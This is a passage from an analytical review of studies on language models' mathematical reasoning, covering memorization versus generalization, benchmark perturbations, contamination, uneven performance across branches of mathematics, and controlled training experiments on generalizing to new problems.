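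Hong and colleagues also argue from the lower LeetCode scores that mathematical skill depends partly on the training distribution and doesn't carry over well even to similar tasks. They concede that the LeetCode problems may be harder, but think unfamiliarity is the more likely reason, because repeated attempts nearly closed the gap. Llama-3.2-3B solved 27% of the LeetCode versions in one attempt and about 90% when given 200 attempts, close to its result on MATH. This shows that the model could often reach the right answer, but not why it usually failed to, and 200 attempts also give it many chances to guess correctly.

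### An irrelevant clause

The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding irrelevant clauses to problems. One problem asked for a total number of kiwis and mentioned that five were smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted those five and answered 185 instead of 190. Another problem gave the current prices of school supplies and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off the current prices. Including eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause in the prompt didn't restore the scores of the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues highlight, although some weaker models improved a lot.

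These mistakes look like the result of memorized methods, since the models turned a familiar phrase into a familiar operation. But a reader might also assume that the clause matters, because word problems rarely include details that the solver should ignore. Someone who mentions the small kiwis may want them left out of the count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 test of this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Scores on all 945 fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept only 117 of the problems. For example, it rejected a clause about a bag having held a different weight last season and kept one about a discount on purchases larger than the one in the question.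 On those 117 problems, the three models scored 0 to 2 points lower with the clause than without it, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

The result suggests that ambiguity caused much of the original drop. GPT-4o is an especially useful comparison because it was in the original study and also did well on the filtered problems. However, if language models share a tendency to treat irrelevant details as relevant, GPT-5.5, as the filter, would reject exactly the problems that the other models get wrong. Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses and GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so the two often disagreed, but the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Human judges would provide a better test.

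### Two problems chained together

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined the problems, almost unchanged, in 1,200 pairs, using the answer to the first as a number in the second. In the first problem of one pair, the world has 27 unicorns, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female, so 6 female unicorns live there. In the second problem, 6 is the volume of a locker in cubic inches. That locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's holds 48 cubic inches.

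Two questions give a model two chances to go wrong, so some drop is inevitable. Hosseini and colleagues allow for this by defining the gap as

gap = accuracy on pairs − (accuracy on opening questions × accuracy on follow-up questions)

For example, a model that gets 90% of each kind of question right should solve 81% of the pairs. If it solves only 60%, the gap is −21 points.

GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini scored about the same on GSM8K, but GPT-4o fell short by only 1.1 points and GPT-4o mini by 14.2. The large version of Llama 3 fell short by 4.9 points and the small one by 27.5. Small models trained mainly on mathematics also fell short. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more than 80% of the competition problems in MATH but fewer than 60% of these pairs of school problems.

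Memorized answers don't explain the gap. Hosseini and colleagues had to change a number in every follow-up question to build the pairs, but most models solved the altered questions about as often as the originals when each was asked alone. The researchers attribute the gap to distraction and poor reasoning on the second step. Some models overlooked words such as "each" in the first question when another question followed it. Others solved the first question but made a mistake on the second. Adding an unrelated question to the prompt did little harm, so much of the difficulty came from having to use one answer in the next question.

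Training data may still play a part. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma2 27B on GSM8K solutions, its accuracy at first rose on both single problems and pairs. With further training, its GSM8K score kept rising but its accuracy on pairs fell. The model seems to have adapted to answering one question at a time, and a search for leaked answers would not detect this kind of familiarity.

### Edits that defeat the usual method

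*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared small edits that let a problem's original solution method still work with small edits that make it fail. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds edited 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, once in each way. Both kinds of edit changed the answer but kept the wording close to the original.

| Model | Original | Same method still works | Usual method fails |
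|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B, an older model specialized in mathematics, is a clear case of memorized answers. MATH has a training part, which developers may use freely, and a test part. The model solved 32% of the original problems from the training part, but only 7% after they were edited so that their answers changed. On the test part, its score rose from 5% to 8% after the edits. Greater difficulty can't explain the drop on the training part, because it would have lowered the scores on both parts.

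There is no sign that o1-mini memorized answers, since it did as well after the simple edits as before them. It did worse after the other edits, which could be because it had memorized methods or because the problems became harder. In one original problem, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give presentations. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the edited version, the presenters have an order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. Of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices, 20 work, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the edited version in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one.

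Difficulty alone would not lead a model to give the original problem's answer to a rewritten one. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand, looking only at problems where the model had solved an easier version. They estimate that memorized methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Showing a model the original problem with its solution could also mislead it and make it do worse on the rewritten one.

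The rest of the drop may well come from difficulty. The students often broke the old method by making the mathematics harder, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large to check every case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these problems require harder skills, and they did not time people on the two versions. Therefore, not all of the 16-point drop can be attributed to memorization.

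When a problem changes a rule of mathematics, a memorized method conflicts with the question. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite MATH problems with an invented rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20. After reinforcement learning on MATH, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 74.8% of ordinary problems and 41.2% of the rewritten ones. In one example from the paper, the model used the standard order of operations instead of the new one. People would probably find the invented rules harder too, as they do addition in base nine, so the drop likely overstates how much the model relies on memorized methods.

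### Contamination and reinforcement learning

Contamination can also make training look more effective than it is. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute unreliable results in reinforcement learning research to contamination. A pretrained model may have seen the test problems and their answers but seldom produce the answers when asked. If further training makes it recall them more often, its score rises, and researchers who don't know about the leak may mistake this for better reasoning. This would also explain the effect of meaningless rewards that Ettinger and colleagues noted. It is safer to test the training on problems created after pretraining ended, or on problems with new numbers generated by a program.

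Chen and colleagues looked at a different weakness of benchmarks. Developers normally train on one part of a benchmark and test on another, and they take a good test score as a sign that the model can handle new problems. To check how much this separation matters, Chen and colleagues deliberately trained some models on the test problems. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

gap = (A − B) / A

Here A is the test score of the model trained on the test problems (the "oracle"), and B is that of the model trained on the normal training problems. A large gap between A and B means that seeing the test in advance helps a lot.

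Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on worked MATH solutions gave an A of 64.2% and a B of 42.0%, a relative gap of 35%. With reinforcement learning, A was 74.00% and B was 74.04%, so there was almost no gap. The gap also stayed close to zero on GSM8K, with a Llama model, and with a different reinforcement learning method.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the two parts of these benchmarks are so alike that success on the unseen part is no longer a good test of generalization. They may be right, but we would also expect a model that had learned general methods to score equally well on seen and unseen problems. Or the training may have taught the model little new. Before any reinforcement learning, it scored 68.8% on MATH, and training on a tenth of the problems raised its score to 73.6%, almost as high as training on the full set did.

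Contamination could produce the same result, since if both parts were in the pretraining data, the model would gain little from seeing either again. Chen and colleagues' reason for dismissing this possibility doesn't rule it out. They point out that the trained models outscored the untrained one, but better recall of stored answers would also raise the score.

They also tested how far the benefit of training extends. They trained the model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar in meaning than the last. Compared with the untrained model, it scored 7.25 points higher on the most similar set and 2.5 points lower on the least similar. The loss is only two problems out of 80 and may be due to chance, but the gain clearly shrank as the problems became less familiar.

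## Are models weaker in some branches of mathematics, and does the amount of data explain it?

Language models score much higher in some branches of mathematics than in others. This fits the idea that they do best where they have seen the most text, but that idea is hard to prove because a topology problem has no counterpart in number theory that takes the same steps. Researchers have to compare whole sets of questions instead, and these sets can differ in difficulty as well as in how familiar they are to the model.

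### The highest and lowest scores

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, collected 1,141 new problems from 105 mathematicians and students. They ranged from school olympiad problems to questions close to current research, and the organizers kept them private to avoid contamination. The table shows how 18 models did in nine branches. (The 18 seem to include some models more than once, with different settings.)

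| Branch | Problems | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences and series | 36 | 69.8% | 80.6% | Grok-4.1-Fast |
| Real functions | 115 | 59.4% | 75.1% | Gemini-3-Pro |
| Number theory | 269 | 57.8% | 71.9% | Gemini-3-Pro |
| Geometry | 95 | 48.0% | 65.3% | Grok-4.1-Fast |
| Probability | 24 | 45.7% | 59.7% | Grok-4.1-Fast |
| Linear algebra | 33 | 38.7% | 55.6% | GPT-OSS-120B |
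| Combinatorics | 131 | 31.2% | 51.9% | Gemini-3-Pro |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 30 | 24.7% | 57.8% | Gemini-3-Pro |
| Associative rings and algebras | 24 | 14.6% | 48.6% | Gemini-3-Pro |

The top and bottom rows are 55 points apart. Both are based on few problems, but the standard error of the difference is at most about 11 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

Son and colleagues think that when all models do well or all do badly in a branch, its difficulty is probably the reason. When scores vary widely between models, they take this as a sign of skill specific to that branch. But their figures don't separate the two cases cleanly. The best and worst models are 47 points apart on rings and algebras, which they call uniformly challenging, but only 42 points apart on linear algebra, which they list under high disagreement.

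The choice of problems could also produce gaps between branches. Son and colleagues accepted most problems only after certain models had failed them. Small or medium-sized open models had failed the problems in the easier set, and several large ones had failed most of those in the harder set. GPT-5 averaged 72.2% on the easier set and 26.4% on the harder set. If two branches were equally familiar, but one took nine tenths of its problems from the easier set and the other took nine tenths from the harder set, we would expect GPT-5 to score about 68% in the first and 31% in the second. The branch scores also seem to include 99 flawed questions, which a model gets right only by pointing out the flaw.

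The people who wrote the problems did think training data played a role. Models often easily solved new variations on contest problems. The writers found it easier to stump them with mathematics that was missing from accessible papers, scattered across specialist sources or behind paywalls. Son and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses of current models are "strongly shaped by access to training data". The problem writers had plenty of practice finding those weaknesses, so their view deserves some weight. But nobody tested the effect of obscurity separately from that of difficulty.

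In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) found smaller gaps in widely taught university subjects. Professors wrote the dataset's 1,500 new questions, each with three answer options.

| Subject | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 99.1% | 98.3% | 92.6% |
| Python for scientific computing | 94.4% | 99.0% | 92.3% |
| Linear algebra | 91.5% | 93.9% | 82.6% |
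| Optimization | 89.6% | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Vector calculus | 77.9% | 80.7% | 83.5% |

Raimondi and colleagues suggest that models do well on probability and Python because training data cover them well, but they didn't measure the coverage. Vector calculus is a standard university course too, so a shortage of text doesn't obviously explain its low scores. Its questions may take more work. One probability question asks which values are possible if you roll a die and round down to the nearest multiple of 2 (they are 0, 2, 4 and 6). One vector calculus question asks for the gradient of sin x₁ sin x₃ + x₂² − cos x₁ sin x₂ at the point (0, 0, π/2), which takes three derivatives and a substitution to get (1, −1, 0). The researchers read the wrong answers in vector calculus and found many sign mistakes, incorrect derivatives and misuses of the chain rule.

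The test format makes such slips more likely. Raimondi and colleagues scored the open models by the probability they assigned to each option, without a chain of thought, and told the closed models to reply with only their choice.

The choice of questions can affect scores as much as the branch does. GPT-5 got 99.1% on these probability questions, but no model reached 60% on the probability problems in *SOOHAK*.

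### Why every system scored zero on topology

Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, found an even wider gap when they asked AI systems to prove university-level theorems from 13 areas of mathematics in Lean. Every system scored 0% on topology, including OpenAI's agent Codex running GPT-5.4. The researchers also asked multiple-choice questions about which theorem, concept or strategy would help most with each proof. The table shows how Codex did on both tests in six of the areas.

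| Area | Proofs in Lean | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Real analysis | 25.8% | 90.0% |
| Abstract algebra | 23.3% | 83.3% |
| Linear algebra | 20.0% | 65.0% |
| Geometry | 4.2% | 100.0% |
| Topology | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Geometry and topology were Codex's two best areas on the multiple-choice questions and its two worst in Lean. Limited knowledge of topology in GPT-5.4 should have hurt Codex on both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the poor Lean results by itself.

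Gaps in Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems written in Lean, may explain part of the difference. A textbook proof can cite a known theorem by name, but a Lean proof can do so only if Mathlib contains the theorem. Otherwise the prover must first derive it from more basic facts. Yuan and colleagues give an example from geometry, about when a ball in a curved space must have constant curvature. A standard proof uses the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which Mathlib lacked, along with several definitions needed to state the problem. Yuan and colleagues set aside 23 problems because of gaps like this. In other cases Mathlib may have the definitions but few useful theorems, so a proof that takes a few lines on paper becomes very long in Lean, even for an expert topologist.

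The proofs that Codex found fit this explanation. Most of the agents' successful proofs were short, often because the library already had a suitable theorem, and only seven of Codex's proofs built a chain of three or more intermediate results.

A thin library may also leave models with fewer formal proofs to train on. Yuan and colleagues consider both causes possible. To separate them, researchers could add the missing theorems to Mathlib and test the same model again without retraining it. If its score rose, the missing theorems were at least part of the cause.

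The zero in topology may also rest on very few problems. The paper gives the number of topology problems as 8, 25 or 28 in different places, and the Lean results add up only with 8. Codex proved 14.1% of all the theorems. At that rate, it would have a 30% chance of failing all 8 problems, but only a 2% chance of failing all 25. The perfect multiple-choice score is also limited evidence, because recognizing a useful theorem among several options is much easier than writing a proof, even an informal one.

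### One general ability or many separate ones?

To tell whether models have a separate skill for each branch, we need to know whether the models that do well in one subject also do well in others, which average scores don't show.

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects. The subjects come from MMLU, a benchmark that also covers law, history and medicine, and only a few are mathematical. Xie and colleagues used item response theory to estimate each model's ability in every subject, then calculated a general ability that agrees as closely as possible with all 56 subject abilities.

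The number s measures how far each subject departs from the general ability, and it converts to a correlation by the formula r = √(1 − s²). For the median subject, s is 0.106, so the correlation is about 0.99. Several of the exceptions are in mathematics, where the correlation is about 0.92 for high-school mathematics, 0.84 for abstract algebra and 0.66 for college mathematics.

Such a strong common factor is some evidence that models don't learn each subject in isolation. If they did, and their training data differed, we would expect some models to be strong in law and weak in history, and others the reverse. But the sample weakens this argument because its models share much of their training data. About 98% are community-made variants, and most descend from a few closely related models. The common factor might also arise because larger models trained on more text improve in every subject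 at once, even if learning one subject doesn't help with another.

A common factor is also compatible with large gaps between branches. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% in algebra, and 10%, 30% and 50% in topology. The correlation between the two branches is perfect, yet each model is 30 points worse at topology. Either scarce data or harder questions could cause that gap. The analysis is therefore some evidence about whether skills develop together, but very little about whether accuracy rises with familiarity.

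The exceptions in mathematics could mean that some developers gave their models extra mathematical training, or they could come from guessing. Half of the models with a recorded size had about 7 billion parameters, and on most questions in abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, fewer than half of the models were right. About a fifth of all the questions did not separate strong models from weak ones. These questions were especially common in a few subjects, including abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, and the average accuracy on them was 17.1%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

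Among the newer models tested in *SOOHAK*, three each lead at least one of the nine branches in the table. GPT-5 leads none of them, although it had the highest overall score on the easier set. If one ability determined every score, the same model should lead every branch, apart from chance. This is weak evidence of separate strengths, because several branches have so few problems that luck could decide which model comes first.

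### Carrying a theorem into a neighboring branch

A model may perform well in two neighboring branches and still make mistakes when it moves a result from one to the other. In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to restate theorems in the language of a more general or more specific theory.

For example, every vector space has a basis, which is a set of elements that combine in exactly one way to give each element of the space. A module is like a vector space, but the numbers that multiply its elements need not allow division. A field is a number system in which you can divide by anything except zero, so the theorem restated for modules is that every module over a field has a basis. A model that replaces "vector space" with "module" but leaves out the field makes the theorem false. The numbers 0 and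 1, with addition modulo 2, form a module over the integers that has no basis, because 0 × 1 and 2 × 1 both give 0.

Wang and colleagues' main test used 45 theorems. When the models translated toward the more general theory, they made the claim too broad 60.6% of the time and never made it too narrow. In the other direction, they made it too narrow 28.3% of the time and too broad 0.3% of the time. All seven models showed this pattern. Random mistakes would have produced both kinds of error in both directions.

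However, many of the broader claims are still true. In a separate test on another 45 theorems, Claude Opus 5 left out the condition in all 21 cases where doing so was harmless. A mathematician might welcome some of these changes as generalizations. The model did better in the 12 cases where the broader claim would have been false, keeping the original scope in 6 of them.

An explicit instruction helped only partly. When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 5 to state every condition it needed, it included the condition in 33 of 37 translations toward the general theory, up from 8. But it also included it more often in the other direction (25 of 37, up from 19), where the vocabulary already implies the condition. So Opus 5 could supply the condition but was poor at judging when the theorem needed one.

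Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned which terms correspond between branches, but not that conditions must carry over too. A shortage of text on either branch probably isn't the cause, because vector spaces and modules are both standard textbook subjects, though texts that translate between the two may be rarer. The study tests only translation, so it doesn't show that models solve fewer problems when the method comes from a neighboring branch.

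### Could the unevenness last?

In a January 2026 interview with the research organization Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto described a similar split between knowledge and skill. Litt thought that models knew more than people in some subjects but hadn't learned the techniques a student with the same knowledge would have. When asked to prove a statement in algebraic geometry, he said, a model mostly looked for something close in the literature and added one or two steps of reasoning, while it made more of a real attempt at questions in combinatorics. Litt stressed that this was only an impression.

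Litt rated the models as weak in algebraic geometry and number theory but strong at inequalities, and suspected that they were strong at optimization too. Litt explained this partly by training data, guessing that material on inequalities is much more plentiful and easier to generate, and that experts at OpenAI had produced a lot of data on optimization. Tools also matter, since a program can search for counterexamples to an inequality, while for many questions in algebraic geometry there is probably no useful program to write. Such programs, like a well-stocked Mathlib, give models an advantage in some branches that doesn't depend on familiarity.

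Branch labels such as "number theory" are also coarse. Number theory is among the branches where models do best in *SOOHAK*, but much of that benchmark's easier set resembles contest problems, whereas Litt was talking about research.

Litt argued that a much better model could still be worse than human specialists in some areas. Research draws on many different abilities, and even excellent mathematicians often can't prove each other's theorems. Litt suggested thinking of a model as one mathematician, with its own strengths and weaknesses. Litt also warned against drawing strong conclusions from which areas are weak today, since there are only a few leading models and they tend to solve the same problems.

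Progress since then has been much faster than Litt expected. Litt put the chance that an existing approach would lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at about 15%. Litt also predicted that AI would not solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, on its own in that time. Alpöge's proof with Claude came ten months later. Because Alpöge took part in the work, the second prediction may still stand. But the Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory, one of the fields where Litt had found the models weak, so that weakness did not limit them for long.

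A breakthrough in one branch of mathematics doesn't mean models are equally strong in all of them. Models also remain uneven across broader domains. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the organization's mathematics index in September 2026 but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The mathematics index combines many tests into one number, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-6 Astra is still worse at ring theory than at series. The scores by branch in *SOOHAK*, *CompMath-MCQ* and *MathAdv* all come from older models.

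### How to test whether data is the cause

None of these benchmark studies measured how much text on each branch the models had learned from. Comparing that amount with accuracy would give a result that is hard to interpret, because popular branches may have both more text and easier questions, and the *SOOHAK* table has only nine branches to compare.

A better test would compare several models that learned from different mixtures of text. A suitable regression is

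log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b + β log V

Here p is the probability that a model correctly answers a question in a given branch, a is the model's general ability, and b is how easy the questions in that branch are for all models. V is the number of tokens on that branch in the model's own training data, and β measures how much the extra text helps.

Suppose models A and B learned from the same amount of text on number theory, but B learned from four times as much text on topology as A did. Model A scores 60% in number theory and 30% in topology, while B scores 65% and 50%. The small difference in number theory reflects B's greater general ability. The rest of B's lead in topology gives a β of about 0.46, so each doubling of the text raises the odds of a correct answer by about 37%. Difficulty can't explain this lead, because both models answered the same questions. If β were close to zero across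 many models and branches, the amount of data would be a poor explanation for the gaps.

The regression would need models with public training data, such as GPT-J-6B and Olmo 3. Researchers would still have to assign each document to a branch, even though text on algebra may well help with topology. The count for each branch should also include the problems used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since a small set of well-chosen problems may matter more than a large amount of ordinary text.

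An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could train one copy of a model on extra topology and another on the same amount of extra number theory, then see whether each improves mainly in its own branch.

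## When the training data is known, which new problems can a model solve?

Companies keep the training data of their strongest models secret. So researchers have to choose the data themselves, change one thing about it and compare the results if they want to show that the data causes a success or a failure.

Researchers can control the training data by training a small model from scratch on artificial problems. This gives them full control, but the model has no other training. They can also train an existing model further on problems they choose. This is more realistic, but the earlier training remains partly unknown, so the experiment measures only the effect of the added problems.

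### New combinations of known operations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on short strings of letters. The models learned operations such as F1, which shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet (rot-13), and F2, which moves the first letter of the string to the end. For example, to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, a model wrote the intermediate string NCCY as its chain of thought, then answered CCYN.

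| Test | Example of training | Example of test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair of operations | F1 then F2 | F1 then F2 | 100% |
| New pair, both operations known | F1–F1, F1–F2 and F2–F1 | F2–F2 | 0.01% |
| New pair, one operation unknown | F1–F1 | F1–F2 | 0% |
| Both operations unknown | F1–F1 | F2–F2 | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought mostly copies patterns from the training data and is a "brittle mirage" outside that data. The last two rows of the table don't support this, because neither a model nor a mathematician who had seen only F1 could know what the new label, F2, meant.

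A new pair of known operations is a fairer test. The models always got the intermediate string right and almost always got the final answer wrong. But in the training data for this example, only F1 follows F2, so a model that learned "after F2, apply F1" would answer every training question correctly. Zhao and colleagues report a mistake of this kind by a model trained only on F1 followed by F2. Asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, the model found the correct intermediate string, UHFC, and then applied F2. It had learned a narrower rule than the researchers intended, but little in its training data favored the broader one.

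The test of length has a similar weakness. The models trained only on strings of four letters and scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six. One model, given the five letters IGLLQ, returned four letters. The models did better on new lengths when Zhao and colleagues prepared the training text to expose them to a range of lengths.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models. On new pairs of known operations, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 8.5% and Qwen3 with 14 billion scored 0.01%. These results weaken the objection that the models are too small to be a good guide to commercial ones, but the training may still have been too narrow. The fine-tuning used about three million examples of a few fixed patterns (24,000 steps of 128 examples each), which could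 have made a flexible model rigid. Commercial models practice following instructions in a huge number of combinations, and these models lacked that kind of experience.

The failures were also easy to repair. Adding about 0.015% of the unseen data was enough for a model to start handling a new operation. For four-letter strings, of which there are 456,976, this would be about 69 examples. Zhao and colleagues see this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. It also shows that the failure was not deep, since the models needed so little data to learn the new operation.

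Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem as well:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + sampling error

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The formula sets a ceiling on the error, so it guarantees that a model that does well in training will do well on similar problems, but it doesn't imply that the model will do badly on different ones. If we count each wrong answer as an error of 1 and the two distributions don't overlap, the ceiling is at least 2, or 200%, which is consistent with any score, including a perfect one.

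### Problems slightly beyond the pretraining range

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) gave their models much more varied training. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems.

In one such problem, Westhaven City has 3 high schools, 3 elementary schools and 2 medical schools, or 8 schools in total. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools, so it has 8. Evervale City has twice as many medical schools as Brightford, so it has 16. Evervale has 22 schools in total, which leaves 6 high schools and elementary schools. It has 2 more elementary schools than high schools, so it has 2 high schools and 4 elementary schools. The researchers could lengthen a problem by adding more linked quantities, or keep the calculation and replace the schools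 with animals in a zoo.

They measured success with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If every attempt at a problem has the same independent probability p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For example, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% on that problem but a pass@128 of 72%. Pass@1 measures the model's reliability, while pass@128 measures whether it can find the solution at all. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@128, it has made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. To exclude lucky guesses, Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if the final answer and every intermediate quantity were right.

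The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Within 128 attempts, the pretrained model solved nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of the model with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths.

On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond that range, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on new problems of the same length. It also raised pass@128 by up to 26 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any the model had trained on. So the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

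The model earned almost no reward from practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce attempts that succeed, and a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 0.6% chance of earning any reward in six attempts. Researchers may disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new skills partly because it adds little when the practice problems are already easy for the model or far too hard for it.

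Mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, also helped. In this stage, the model kept learning to predict text, but mostly from problems with 11 to 14 operations. With the same compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the longest problems.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether skill carried over between settings. They pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but the only school problems they included had two operations. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths. Models failed to learn the longer school problems if school problems had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but with 1% they did well even on those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

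A model with no school problems in its pretraining data had never seen phrases such as "elementary school", so it had to learn the vocabulary and the calculation at once. Commercial models rarely have this problem. The 1% threshold may not apply elsewhere either, because it corresponds to 100 million tokens here and the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of tokens matters. The content of the examples also matters. In another test, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but came in every length, and the model then improved on school problems even when its further training used only zoo problems.

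### New maps and longer routes

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find the shortest route between two places on a grid, then tested separately how they handled new surroundings and longer routes. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, which describes a similar experiment, gives the human example of someone who has learned to find the shortest routes in New York and can do the same in Paris with a map.

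Tong and colleagues first trained each model on random walks through all the maps so it could learn which places were connected. They then fine-tuned it on shortest routes from a single map of 2,000 places. In the test, the model received a start and a destination and had to write the whole route as a list of compass directions, without a chain of thought.

The models found a shortest route on new maps more than 90% of the time. Even a model that had trained on routes from about 16% of the training map averaged 94% on three new maps. None of the places on those maps had appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the fine-tuning and test routes did not overlap. The theorem from Zhao and colleagues allows any error rate in this case, but the model still did well. The model had seen the new maps in its random walks, but no examples of shortest routes on them.

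The variety of the training questions mattered more than the number of solutions to each. With a small training budget, training on many questions with one solution each led to a 94% success rate on new maps. With the same budget, training on fewer questions with 32 solutions each led to 82%.

The models did much worse on routes longer than those in the fine-tuning data. This might be only because a longer route gives a model more chances to make a mistake. To check this, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts of familiar length and asked the model for each part separately.

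| Measure | Routes of 21–30 steps | Routes of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, among routes with both parts correct | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The success rate on whole routes fell by about 24 points between the two columns, but the rate at which the models could solve both parts fell by only 5 points. If the figure in the last row had stayed at 81.1%, the success rate on the longer routes would have been about 71% instead of 53%. So most of the decline came from routes where the models could solve both parts but not the whole. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they chained two school problems together.

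However, cutting a route in two also makes it easier to find, because it gives the model one of the places along the way. Without the cut, the model must work out that place itself, which gets harder as the number of possible routes grows. The comparison therefore shows that accumulated small errors can't explain the whole decline, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar length explains the rest.

The models also had to answer directly, without writing out a chain of thought. Doing so might have let them plan a route in stages, but Tong and colleagues found that more elaborate ways of generating an answer did not fix the failures on long routes. Training on slightly longer routes did help, which agrees with the results on word problems, where practice just beyond the familiar range helped most.

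Tong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning never beat the best fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues found large gains from reinforcement learning, but over models that had received only pretraining, so the two results are compatible.

The limit on length may also be less sharp outside artificial tests. According to *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), models that read images hit a sharp limit in artificial mazes, but on real maps they solved some routes of more than ten steps.

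### Larger cases, combined skills and new methods

Sun and colleagues ran similar tests on more conventional mathematics in *OMEGA*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on problems that differed from the training problems in one of three ways.

| Difference | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Larger case | Find the greatest common divisor of 3,450 and 24,380 (230) | The same for numbers with a larger common divisor |
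| Combined skills | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 (x² + 1) |
| New method | Solve −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0 (3, 5 and −4/9) | Solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 (about 0.196) |

In the last row, a student can solve the training problem by listing the fractions that could be roots and testing each one. That fails on the test problem, because its only real root isn't a fraction. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵. Its solutions are t⁵ = 8 and t⁵ = −4, and both give the same x.

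On larger cases, the benefit depended on the kind of problem. In logic puzzles that the model initially solved 30% of the time, training added 61 points at the difficulty levels it had practiced and 53 points at harder ones. In geometry, training added 31 points at practiced levels and 8 at harder ones. For greatest common divisors, accuracy one level above the training problems rose only from 6% to 10%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen too little geometry in pretraining. They also note that geometry is inherently complex, and they did not test the two explanations separately.

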